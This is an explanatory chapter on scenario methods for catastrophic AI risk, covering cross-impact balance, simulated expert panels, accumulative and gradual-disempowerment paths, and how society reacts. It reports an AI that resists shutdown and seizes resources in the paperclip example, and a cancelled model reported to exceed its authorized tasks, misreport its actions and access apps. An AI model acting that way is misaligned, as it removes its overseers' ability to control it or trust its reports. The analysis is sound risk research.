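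This reply supports publishing the whole calculation, but it gives little support for quoting the final figure alone, which hides the assumptions again. A conclusion is also more secure the less it depends on the guesses. Anterola and colleagues estimated the extra cybercrime that would follow from giving the public unrestricted access to the most advanced AI models of mid-2026. Their central figure was about $68 billion a year, based largely on their own assumptions. The true figure could be several times lower and still far exceed the $1 billion they used as a benchmark. Their result for access limited to vetted customers was much less secure, because it depended on how well the vetting worked, and they had no measurements of that. They gave no overall probability for biological misuse, because the evidence they needed on the hardest stages did not exist.

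## Testing which developments can occur together

Event trees and chains of conditional probabilities don't work well for developments that form a loop. For example, weak oversight can lead to accidents, which can lead to stronger oversight, which can slow the release of new systems and change how many accidents follow. An analyst can instead list each factor's possible states and ask which combinations would last. Even eight factors with three states each have 6,561 combinations, so the analyst also needs a rule for choosing among them.

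*Cross-impact balance* tests which developments can occur together. It scores how developments influence one another and finds the combinations in which they support one another. Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward introduced the general approach, cross-impact analysis, in 1968, and critics objected to building complex calculations on experts' rough judgments. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a version that Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, which needs little more than addition. It is typically used in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research center where the method began.

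### Scoring the influences

The analyst first chooses the factors and two or more states for each. Experts then judge how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. They score only direct influences, because the calculation accounts for the indirect ones. Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another factor add up to zero, so that support for one state counts against its alternatives.

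Suppose three factors describe how companies release a powerful new kind of AI. The scores below are invented. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Rushed | Paced | Weak | Strong | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed deployment | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Paced deployment | | | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Weak oversight | +2 | −2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Strong oversight | −2 | +2 | | | −2 | +2 |
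| Frequent incidents | −1 | +1 | −x | +x | | |
| Rare incidents | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

The unknown x measures how strongly frequent incidents push governments to tighten oversight. The last row represents complacency, meaning that companies hurry when nothing has gone wrong lately.

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the rows for its three states. Take rushed deployment, weak oversight and frequent incidents, with x = 1:

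- Rushed deployment gets +2 from weak oversight and −1 from frequent incidents, a total of +1. Paced deployment gets −1.
- Weak oversight gets +2 from rushed deployment and −1 from frequent incidents, a total of +1. Strong oversight gets −1.
- Frequent incidents get +2 from rushed deployment and +1 from weak oversight, a total of +3. Rare incidents get −3.

Every factor is in its best-supported state, so the combination is *consistent*. The combination of paced deployment, strong oversight and rare incidents also passes, with totals of +1, +1 and +3. The other six combinations fail.

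If x = 3, weak oversight gets 2 − 3 = −1 and strong oversight gets +1, so the dangerous combination is no longer consistent. The safe combination contains no frequent incidents, so it is unaffected and is now the only consistent one. At x = 2, weak and strong oversight tie at zero. A tie counts as consistent, so the dangerous combination is inconsistent only when x is greater than 2.

In symbols, let zᵢ be the state of factor i in the combination, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be the score for its influence on state l of factor j. The total support for state l is

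θⱼ(l) = Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

where the sum covers every factor i except j. The combination is consistent if

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

for every factor j and every state l that it could be in.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the effect of indirect influences with five people who affect one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, two of the people, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other.

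Adding scores can reproduce logical conditions such as the AND gate of a fault tree. Suppose each failed safeguard gives "accident" +1 and "no accident" −1, and each working one gives "accident" −2 and "no accident" +2. With two safeguards, "accident" has the higher total only if both have failed. Weimer-Jehle proves that a large enough matrix can represent any system with a finite number of states, though this may require extra factors.

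He also proves that multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the result. The method therefore gives the same answer even if every link is a tenth as strong. It can identify a self-sustaining loop, but not how quickly or forcefully the loop would act.

### From one combination to the next

An inconsistent combination should not last, because at least one factor has more support for a different state. A procedure called *succession* moves that factor to its best-supported state, adds up the scores again and repeats until it reaches a consistent combination or enters a cycle. With x = 3, for example, a world that starts with rushed deployment, weak oversight and frequent incidents moves first to strong oversight, then to paced deployment, and then to rare incidents. This negative feedback is strong enough to break the chain at x = 3, but at x = 1 it is too weak to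 change anything.

If several factors are not in their best-supported states, the analyst has to decide which to change first. The *global* rule changes all of them at once. The *local* rule changes only the factor with the largest gap between the support for its current state and the support for its best-supported state. Another rule changes the fastest factor first, and a fourth limits each change to a neighboring state, such as from low to medium. The table shows where the six inconsistent combinations lead when x = 1. "Danger" means rushed deployment, weak oversight and frequent incidents, and "safety" means the opposite of all three. For the third column, deployment is the fastest factor and oversight the slowest.

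| Starting combination | Local rule | Fastest factor first | Global rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed, weak, rare | Danger | Danger | Danger |
| Rushed, strong, rare | Danger | Safety | Never settles |
| Paced, weak, rare | Danger | Danger | Never settles |
| Rushed, strong, frequent | Safety | Safety | Never settles |
| Paced, weak, frequent | Safety | Danger | Never settles |
| Paced, strong, frequent | Safety | Safety | Safety |

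Under the local rule, starting points with frequent incidents end in safety and those with rare incidents end in danger, because incidents encourage caution. If the fastest factor moves first, the outcome depends only on the initial state of oversight, since companies change course before regulators can react. The global rule produces cycles. When the starting point combines rushed deployment, strong oversight and frequent incidents, the strong oversight slows deployment while the rushed deployment weakens oversight. Both changes reverse at the next step, and the cycle repeats forever.

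The choice of rule never affects which combinations are consistent, but here it changes the outcome for four of the six starting points. An analyst who reports where the world is heading therefore has to justify the rule as carefully as the scores.

### A model of global collapse

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research center, has applied the method to the whole world. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes 11 factors, including types of government, war, food, energy and the rollout of information technology. Each factor has three to five possible states. The team made 1,832 judgments about how these states would influence one another in 2040. Of about 4.05 million possible combinations of states, 11 are consistent.

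In one of them, which the team calls "Mad Max", central governments have largely disappeared, the world economy and industrial food production have failed, and violence is widespread. About 17 percent of all combinations lead to it under the model's succession rule. Its states also support one another more strongly than those of the other two combinations Homer-Dixon describes in detail, with a total score of 103 compared with 85 and 66. Specialists studying what could make a collapse irreversible can draw candidate causes from the matrix and examine them one by one. For example, the influence of absent governments on the breakdown of international order has a score of +3.

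The combination with a score of 85 is the "Hope Attractor", with strong democracies, low violence and a breakthrough in clean energy. Only about 1.3 percent of combinations lead to it, but Homer-Dixon reports that one of them is just four steps from the present state of the world. A single step can be very large, such as moving the world economy from low growth to guided growth.

He calls the Hope Attractor "neither speculative nor aspirational" because it emerges from the mathematics. But the mathematics only derives the consequences of the team's judgments, so the result can be no more reliable than they are. The scores also measure how confident the team was that an influence exists, whereas Weimer-Jehle's measure how strong the influence is. A small effect that the team was very sure of would therefore count for more than a large one it was less sure of.

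The number of combinations leading to each outcome is even less reliable. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version in which about 10,000 combinations led to the hopeful outcome, compared with 51,733 in the new one. The earlier results used the global rule, and the new ones use a local rule that forbids certain jumps. Some of the fivefold increase may therefore come from the change of rule rather than from a new finding about the world.

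Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect scoring errors to be generally unbiased and therefore to cancel out. This would be reasonable if many independent people had each supplied a few scores, but a small team that works together can make the same mistake in hundreds of cells. They acknowledge that their team cannot reflect every worldview and plan to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own scores.

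### AI-simulated expert panels

Filling in a large matrix takes a long time, and the Cascade team needed 18 months of preliminary work before it produced its 2025 version. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, use a language model to do this work. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview plays all five experts on a panel that discusses Germany's energy transition up to 2050, with one expert each for policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. Their instructions are to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but they must reach a consensus on every item.

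The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which required 1,890 scores, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A computer then ran 10,000 simulations, changing the scores at random, with larger changes where confidence was low. Ten simulated stakeholders, representing groups such as industry, trade unions and consumers, chose one pathway from a shortlist of four. Three more simulated experts then turned this pathway into numbers for energy models, such as a carbon price for each period.

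The share of simulations in line with net-zero emissions rose toward 2050. The chosen pathway makes its main shift around 2035 and uses little hydrogen. Neither result is strong evidence about Germany, because the stakeholders were instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero, and policy tightened in 2045 through a random draw rather than the influence of other factors.

The main advantages are that the process is fast and easy to repeat. Ross and Ross say it takes days instead of months, so an analyst can rerun it with a different panel to see what changes. They also keep full transcripts, more than 250,000 words in this case, which lets a reader trace any score to the argument behind it. But neither a transcript nor agreement among five experts played by one model can show that a score is right. Ross and Ross suggest having a different model play each expert, which would help somewhat.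 A better check would be to have human specialists score a sample of the same cells without seeing the model's answers.

### Shocks, regimes and uncertain scores

A list of consistent combinations leaves out sudden events and uncertainty in the scores. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) adds both to the method, using the matrix from the German panel. Ross ran each specification 500 times, with each run covering six periods from 2025 to 2050.

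| Type of run | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | Random changes to the scores, 4.5 times as large in 2030 | On average, 43% of periods end in an inconsistent combination |
| Alternative regimes | Three versions of the matrix, each kept for a whole run | High emissions stay at or near zero |
| Uncertain scores | New scores each period, drawn around the panel's estimates | 2.8% of runs end in high emissions |
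| Random shocks only | Continuing disturbances to the scores and totals | High emissions stay at or near zero |

In the three-factor example, suppose the world starts in the dangerous combination with x = 1, and a scandal raises x to 3 for a single step. Oversight becomes strong. Under the local rule, deployment then slows and incidents become rare even if x falls back to 1, so the brief shock moves the world permanently from danger to safety. An alternative regime would keep x at 3 throughout. If x is instead uncertain and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 2 in about 16 percent of draws, and the dangerous combination is consistent in the other 84 percent.

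Ross measures how unsettled a combination is by taking the support for each factor's current state, subtracting the support for the best alternative, and keeping the lowest result as the margin. A combination with a margin below zero is inconsistent. For example, rushed deployment, strong oversight and rare incidents have a margin of −4, because support totals −2 for strong oversight and +2 for weak oversight. Ross calls the sum of the shortfalls over a whole pathway its burden, which averaged 16.5 in the runs with a one-off shock.

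Ross's settings partly determine these results. The original matrix has one dominant consistent combination, with net-zero emissions, a strong grid and high investment. Most periods would end in that combination if succession ran to completion, so he stops it after seven moves per period to keep the pathways varied. The 43 percent figure therefore reflects this limit as well as the shocks.

Of the 500 runs, 14 (2.8 percent) end in high emissions. An analyst who used only the central scores would probably have missed this outcome, which illustrates the value of the extension. But the number of such runs depends on how fast the uncertainty grows. In Ross's runs the scores vary six times as widely in 2050 as in 2025, while the simulated panel had agreed on one and a half times. The alternative regimes change the size of the shocks as well as the matrix, so Ross warns against attributing any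 difference between them to the matrix alone and suggests varying one while holding the other fixed.

### Why consistency is not probability

Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe their consistent combinations as the world's "most probable futures", but nothing in the method justifies this. A consistent combination would tend to last if the world reached it, but the world may never reach it and could spend decades moving between combinations that do not last. Counting the starting points that lead to each outcome doesn't solve the problem, because the count gives every starting point equal weight, however unlikely it is.

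Salo, Tosoni and colleagues argue in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that studying only consistent combinations can make a dangerous system look safe. The total risk is the sum, over all combinations, of each combination's probability times the chance of disaster within it, so leaving some out lowers the total unless the analyst compensates elsewhere. Suppose that x = 3 in the example, and that in a given year the world has an 80 percent chance of being in the safe combination, which is the only consistent one. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent in that combination and 5 percent in the others. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1 percent, but an analyst who studied only the consistent combination would report 0.1 percent.

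Salo and colleagues also object that the test is too strict. In one of Weimer-Jehle's published examples, only 3 of 324 combinations pass, and Salo and colleagues construct matrices in which none do. Such results can also be informative. In the AI example, no combination is consistent if x = 3 and complacency is stronger, so that rare incidents give rushed deployment +3 instead of +1. Incidents lead to strong oversight, deployment slows and incidents become rare. Companies then rush again, oversight weakens and incidents return. A report that listed only consistent combinations would omit this cycle, even though it passes through the dangerous combination every time.

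As an alternative, Salo and colleagues replace the scores with a ratio of probabilities:

C = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio is how many times more likely A becomes once B is known to have happened. A ratio of 1 means the two are independent. In the blackout example, the chance that the fault reaches every company rises from 30 to 43 percent if the fault is hidden, so the ratio is about 1.4. Experts can give ranges instead of exact figures, and a computer finds the lowest and highest total risk that fit all their answers.

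The method has been demonstrated on a model of a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, with nine factors and 1,152 combinations. Based only on the probabilities of the separate states, the upper limit on the probability that radiation doses would exceed a safety threshold was 57.6 percent. Adding the known dependencies lowered it to 57.1 percent, and assuming that six of the factors were almost independent of one another lowered it to 42.7 percent. That assumption produced almost all of the improvement, but a common cause would undermine it. The figures are illustrative and do not describe the safety of the real site.

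Salo and colleagues are right that an upper limit on risk is more useful for safety decisions than a list of stable outcomes. But their method needs an estimate of harm for every combination. Computer models could supply the 1,152 estimates needed for a repository, but nobody could produce them for 4 million possible worlds. The ratio is also symmetric, so it does not show which event causes the other. An analyst who wants to know where to break a loop still needs scores that show the direction of causation.

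Ross accepts that his results are not probabilities. The 2.8 percent is a share of simulated runs and sets no upper limit on the real risk. He describes succession as expert judgment "stepped through time", not a tested theory of how societies change. Scoring takes a lot of work, so the list of factors stays short. Adding shocks or more periods cannot bring in a factor that the panel left out.

### Ruling out incompatible pairs

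*Morphological analysis*, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, uses the same list of factors and states but requires simpler judgments. The analyst decides whether each pair of states could exist together, then keeps every combination that contains no impossible pair. Compatibility is the same in both directions, so each pair needs only one judgment, and the Cascade model would need 916 judgments instead of 1,832.

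The method keeps many more combinations than a search for stable outcomes, including some that would not last. It can therefore find dangerous moments that such a search would miss, but it does not show where any combination leads.

The analyst must also cross out only pairs that are impossible. In the AI example, strong oversight and rushed deployment can occur together. With x = 3, regulators act before companies slow down, so the world passes through a combination containing both on its way from danger to safety. Crossing out the pair because it looks contradictory would remove that combination and one other from the eight. Ross and Ross combine the two approaches by having their simulated panel forbid certain pairs of states, then applying succession to the remaining combinations.

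## Including the social reactions that speed up or stop a chain

In the three-factor example, the result depended on x, which measured how strongly incidents push governments to tighten oversight. The values of x were guesses, but for a real chain an analyst has to estimate such reactions from how people have responded to dangerous technology in the past and are responding now. The estimate matters most for slow chains, which give people years to strike, vote or change the law, whereas a fast chain may be over before anyone reacts.

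### Decisive and accumulative paths

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* path, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes computers, factories and energy to make more paperclips, and it kills people because they might switch it off.

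On the *accumulative* path, many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. No single system is powerful enough to cause that collapse alone. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems with local effects |
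| Spread | Rapidly, through almost everything society depends on | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Course | Fast and in one direction | Slow, with partial recoveries, until a trigger |
| Oversight Kasirzadeh proposes | Central and international, as for nuclear weapons | Many specialized bodies that share data on warning signs |

On the decisive path, people have to react before the system escapes control, so the reaction depends on a few developers and regulators. The accumulative path gives people many more chances to react, but each harm may look too small to justify drastic action.

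### The "perfect storm", link by link

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. These are the background conditions:

- **Manipulation:** AI-made propaganda, tailored to each person, has made rational public debate nearly impossible.
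- **Insecurity:** Criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack power grids. AI has made biological weapons easier to develop, and people cannot tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
- **Surveillance:** Democracies as well as dictatorships monitor their citizens, who censor themselves and trust their institutions less.
- **Economy:** Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
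- **Rights:** Routine invasions of privacy and discriminatory profiling have weakened democratic participation.

The collapse then proceeds in five steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that attempts to restore order fail.
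4. AI systems in health care and communications, which used to make minor errors, make serious ones in the disorder.
5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The first four steps describe a severe global disaster in which the background conditions make each step worse. The claim that the damage could be permanent is the weak point, because the story includes nothing that would keep blocking recovery after the wars. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. But interconnection only explains how a shock spreads. The world economy recovered from COVID-19, partly because countries could share vaccines and resume trade.

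Governments in the story do consider one reform, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes stop it from working. An analyst could add a separate branch in which it works, because a society with secure incomes might respond very differently to the same blackout.

### Disempowerment without a trigger

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow path to permanent human disempowerment that requires no cyberattack or power-seeking AI system. They think extinction could follow. They argue that institutions serve people because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work. If AI does that work, institutions will no longer need people to do it, and people will have less power to steer them.

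In the American *economy*, labor has received about 60 percent of output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that let AI make decisions to outcompete those that keep strict human oversight. Workers would lose income, and with it their influence as consumers. The process could also reinforce itself, because people who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. At first, people might remain rich while losing their say over what the economy produces. Later, AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

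Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss material among themselves could keep such beliefs spreading without people. They could also produce persuasive but harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

The state depends on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and one funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be too. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

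Changes in one area make problems in the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to support people without jobs, those people have an income again, but they depend on the government for it, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the problem has moved from the economy to the state.

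*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns this account into a flowchart that runs from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in the chain, through how society integrates AI and meets people's basic needs.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, which is one reason labor's share of output stayed stable. If AI leaves enough valuable work for people, they keep most of their leverage.

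### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks a chain is unlikely to unfold smoothly. He argues that both accounts include only reinforcing feedback and treat people as "relatively static onlookers", although technological upheaval has often provoked organized resistance. He proposes several social mechanisms that could redirect a chain.

The first reaction is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, the political effect is the same as if AI had caused them.

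Shared beliefs can then lead to organized action. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may organize better. He also expects opposition from "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs or wealth depend on the AI industry.

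Institutions influence which side prevails. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, as with Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere. He suggests that the European Union's tradition of worker protection may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control deployment more tightly.

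The last mechanism is psychological. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others may feel that an AI system limits their freedom and rebel against it, a response that psychologists call *reactance*.

Several of these mechanisms would strengthen a chain, since loyalists, irreversible decisions and emotional attachment could all make AI harder to restrain. Jedlička argues for drawing more branches but gives no assurance that the safer ones will occur.

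### The social singularity

Jedlička also distinguishes the technological singularity, a threshold in the development of AI, from a *social singularity*, a break in social life caused by the expectation that this threshold is near. Most writers on the singularity treat the two as one event. The social singularity can come first, and it might even prevent the technology from arriving. For example, a prediction of superintelligence could be self-defeating if the fear it caused brought to power a government that shut down the largest AI projects.

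A social reaction qualifies only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which excludes ordinary protest and regulatory delay. Jedlička does not say how large the change must be, which makes the idea hard to test. Changes can range from a law that delays one product by a month to a worldwide ban. For scenario analysis, it makes sense to count only changes large enough to be singularity-like outcomes and to treat smaller ones as links in a chain.

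Self-defeating predictions are also hard to evaluate. If the technological singularity never arrives, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have warned people who then prevented the singularity. To tell which, analysts need evidence that particular people changed particular decisions because of the forecast.

### Competition as a reply

Jedlička's claim that the two accounts contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and discusses the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily."

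Their reasons, though published a year and a half before Jedlička's paper, are still the best reply to it. Competition can weaken or delay the effects of public resistance. A company that won't let AI make decisions may lose its customers to one that will. A country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals, so limits need international agreement. The more a rule reduces profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Protest also works less well against a government that can predict it and no longer needs the protesters' labor.

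How much this matters depends on the speed of competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that cautious companies produce 90 percent of an industry's output and grow by 5 percent a year, while companies that delegate decisions to AI produce the rest and grow faster. The time until the two groups are equal in size is

t = ln 9 / ln(growth factor of delegating companies / growth factor of cautious companies)

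| Yearly growth of delegating companies | Their share after 10 years | Time until they produce half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 47 years |
| 25% | 39% | 13 years |

A law that takes ten years to pass would come early in the first case. In the second, its opponents would already control more than a third of the industry and could afford a lot of lobbying.

Both sides can find some support in history. The Luddites and the Swing rioters show that people resist, but Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues, however, predict a world in which governments do not need their people, which has only partial historical precedents.

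### Two reactions in 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, which house the computers AI runs on. The measures were in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*), winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters opposed data center development and that citizens, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures.

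The reaction also reached state politics. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) counts thirteen states with votes on data centers and reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction. In Georgia, where electricity bills had become a campaign issue, Democrats gained control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996. Campaign groups linked to the AI industry spent millions of dollars across the country with little success.

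These votes are good evidence for Jedlička's claim that people will organize, and that money does not always defeat them. They are weaker evidence that resistance can stop a chain, because companies can build in towns that have not voted or in other countries, and candidates who oppose data centers also won for other reasons. The votes also do not amount to a social singularity, which requires a reaction to what people expect AI to become. Mahoney reports that voters were angry about electricity bills and pollution, which are present harms.

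However, a movement's motive may have little effect on the chain. AI-accelerated research needs the computing power that data centers supply, so a movement against data centers over electricity bills could slow that research unintentionally. An analyst who looked only for protests against superintelligence would miss this movement.

The other reaction came from inside OpenAI, which in late September canceled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured how well it stayed within the limits of its authorized tasks and how well it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

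This case is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain than the votes, because OpenAI held back a product despite intense competition among AI companies. But the decision barely interrupted its releases. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Canceling one model is relatively easy for a company with three new ones on the market. A better test of the competition argument would be a company with nothing else to sell, whose rival had just released a better product. OpenAI also set the standard for release itself and could lower it.

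The two cases suggest that reactions to AI are common and sometimes effective against individual projects. Neither has yet slowed AI as a whole, so they do not show whether resistance could stop a chain that many companies and countries are driving at once.

### Institutions that set the pace

Slow institutions may protect people even when nobody is resisting. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think slow human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. They give slow clinical trials as one example. Their argument develops an earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

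Kapoor and colleagues chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's progress. Defenders of existing institutions take only the bottlenecks seriously. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide more time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They want institutions to reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

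Slow institutions delay both a chain of catastrophe and the response to it. If hospitals, courts and ministries take decades to adopt AI, gradual disempowerment also takes decades, and people have time to respond. But a parliament that needs ten years to change its own procedures may also need ten years to regulate AI. The outcome depends on whether the harm or the response is slower, which can differ from one link in the chain to the next.

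Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. The perfect storm begins in infrastructure, so an analyst should not assume that slow adoption will protect the power grid merely because it protects hospitals or courts.

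### Adding reactions to a chain

Jedlička admits that he does not turn his mechanisms into a procedure for writing scenarios. A simple procedure is to ask four questions about every link: who would notice the problem, who could act, how long the action would take, and what might make the reaction worsen the harm. The table applies these questions to links discussed above. The times are rough guesses that an analyst should replace with estimates based on evidence.

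| Link | Who would notice | Who could act | Time needed | How the reaction could worsen the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model exceeds its instructions | The developer's testers | The developer | Days or weeks | Testers hide bad results to avoid a cancellation |
| AI replaces workers across an industry | Workers, unions, statisticians | Employers, unions, lawmakers | Years | Support payments leave people dependent on the state |
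| Police use AI to monitor protesters | Protesters, journalists | Courts, lawmakers | Months or years | Protests lead to more surveillance |
| A cyberattack blacks out several countries | Grid operators | Operators, governments | Hours to weeks | A government blames the wrong country and retaliates |

The person who notices must also have a reason to speak. In gradual disempowerment there may be no obvious warning, because the economy can grow while people lose influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Someone has to start collecting these figures before the chain begins to provide a baseline for later comparison.

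"The government" is too vague an answer to the second question. The analyst should name the office, its legal power to act, and what it would lose by acting. A company should be less likely to withdraw a product voluntarily if it would lose most of its revenue by doing so than if it has several others to sell.

The third answer should include the time it takes to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. Past cases can help estimate this time. In Georgia, opponents of higher electricity bills won two seats on the five-member utility commission in 2025, and a third seat in November 2026 gave Democrats control. The political part of that reaction took about a year, and the new commission still has to change its policies.

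Delay is especially damaging when harm grows exponentially. If harm doubles every D months and the reaction takes L months, the harm is 2^(L/D) times its original size when the reaction takes effect. Suppose it doubles every six months, and people need three months to notice, twelve to decide and nine to act. After those 24 months, the harm will have grown 16-fold. An agreement made in advance that cut the decision to six months would reduce the growth to 8-fold.

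The last question needs at least two answers, one for when the reaction is too weak and one for when it is aimed at the wrong target. For example, a government that mistakes a software fault for an attack may do more damage than the fault itself. In an event tree, the reaction then has three branches, in which it weakens the chain, has no effect, or makes it worse. In a cross-impact matrix, its score can be positive in some states and negative in others.

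Finally, the analyst should check whether the same office appears in several rows of the column listing who could act, because those reactions are then not independent. In the perfect storm, national governments have to restore power, stabilize markets, contain unrest and prevent wars within the same few weeks, and a government that could manage any one of these tasks alone might fail at all four.

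## Writing the chain as a dated story or a game

An analyst who has worked out who would notice each problem, who could act and how long they would need has most of the material for a *narrative scenario*, which puts these details in order and gives them dates. In the event tree for the blackout, the first branch is labelled "staged release fails". In a story, the writer might specify that the supplier sends the update to three small companies on 4 April, sees no errors and sends it to everyone else on 11 April, and that the heat wave arrives on 20 June. The event tree doesn't show how much time passes between events, but the dates in the story show that someone had ten weeks after the full release to test the update on weather data from an earlier heat wave.

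A story also needs motives. In the blackout chain, for example, the last barrier fails when a government refuses to lend its spare equipment, so the writer has to explain which minister refuses, what the minister has heard, and from whom. If the writer can't think of a believable reason for the refusal, the link is probably weaker than it looked on the diagram.

Adding detail makes a story less likely to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland says that vague claims are safer, but that working events out in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each one is unlikely.

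### Six steps for writing the story

1. Fix the starting facts. Write down what is true on the day the story begins, with figures, so that later readers can tell mistakes about the present from mistakes about the future.
2. Date each event, and ask whether people could really do the work in the time between one date and the next.
3. State why each actor acts, using only what that actor knows at the time. In the blackout, the minister does not know that the update is faulty.
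4. Mark the branch points, where a small change would send the story somewhere else.
5. Write at least one contrary branch that starts from the same facts, and give it as much care as the main one.
6. Attach an observable sign to each step, which outsiders could look for by a stated date.

Writers often leave out intermediate predictions, which would let people check a forecast before its final date. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* put the chance of this at about 6 percent and criticized the company for making no intermediate predictions.

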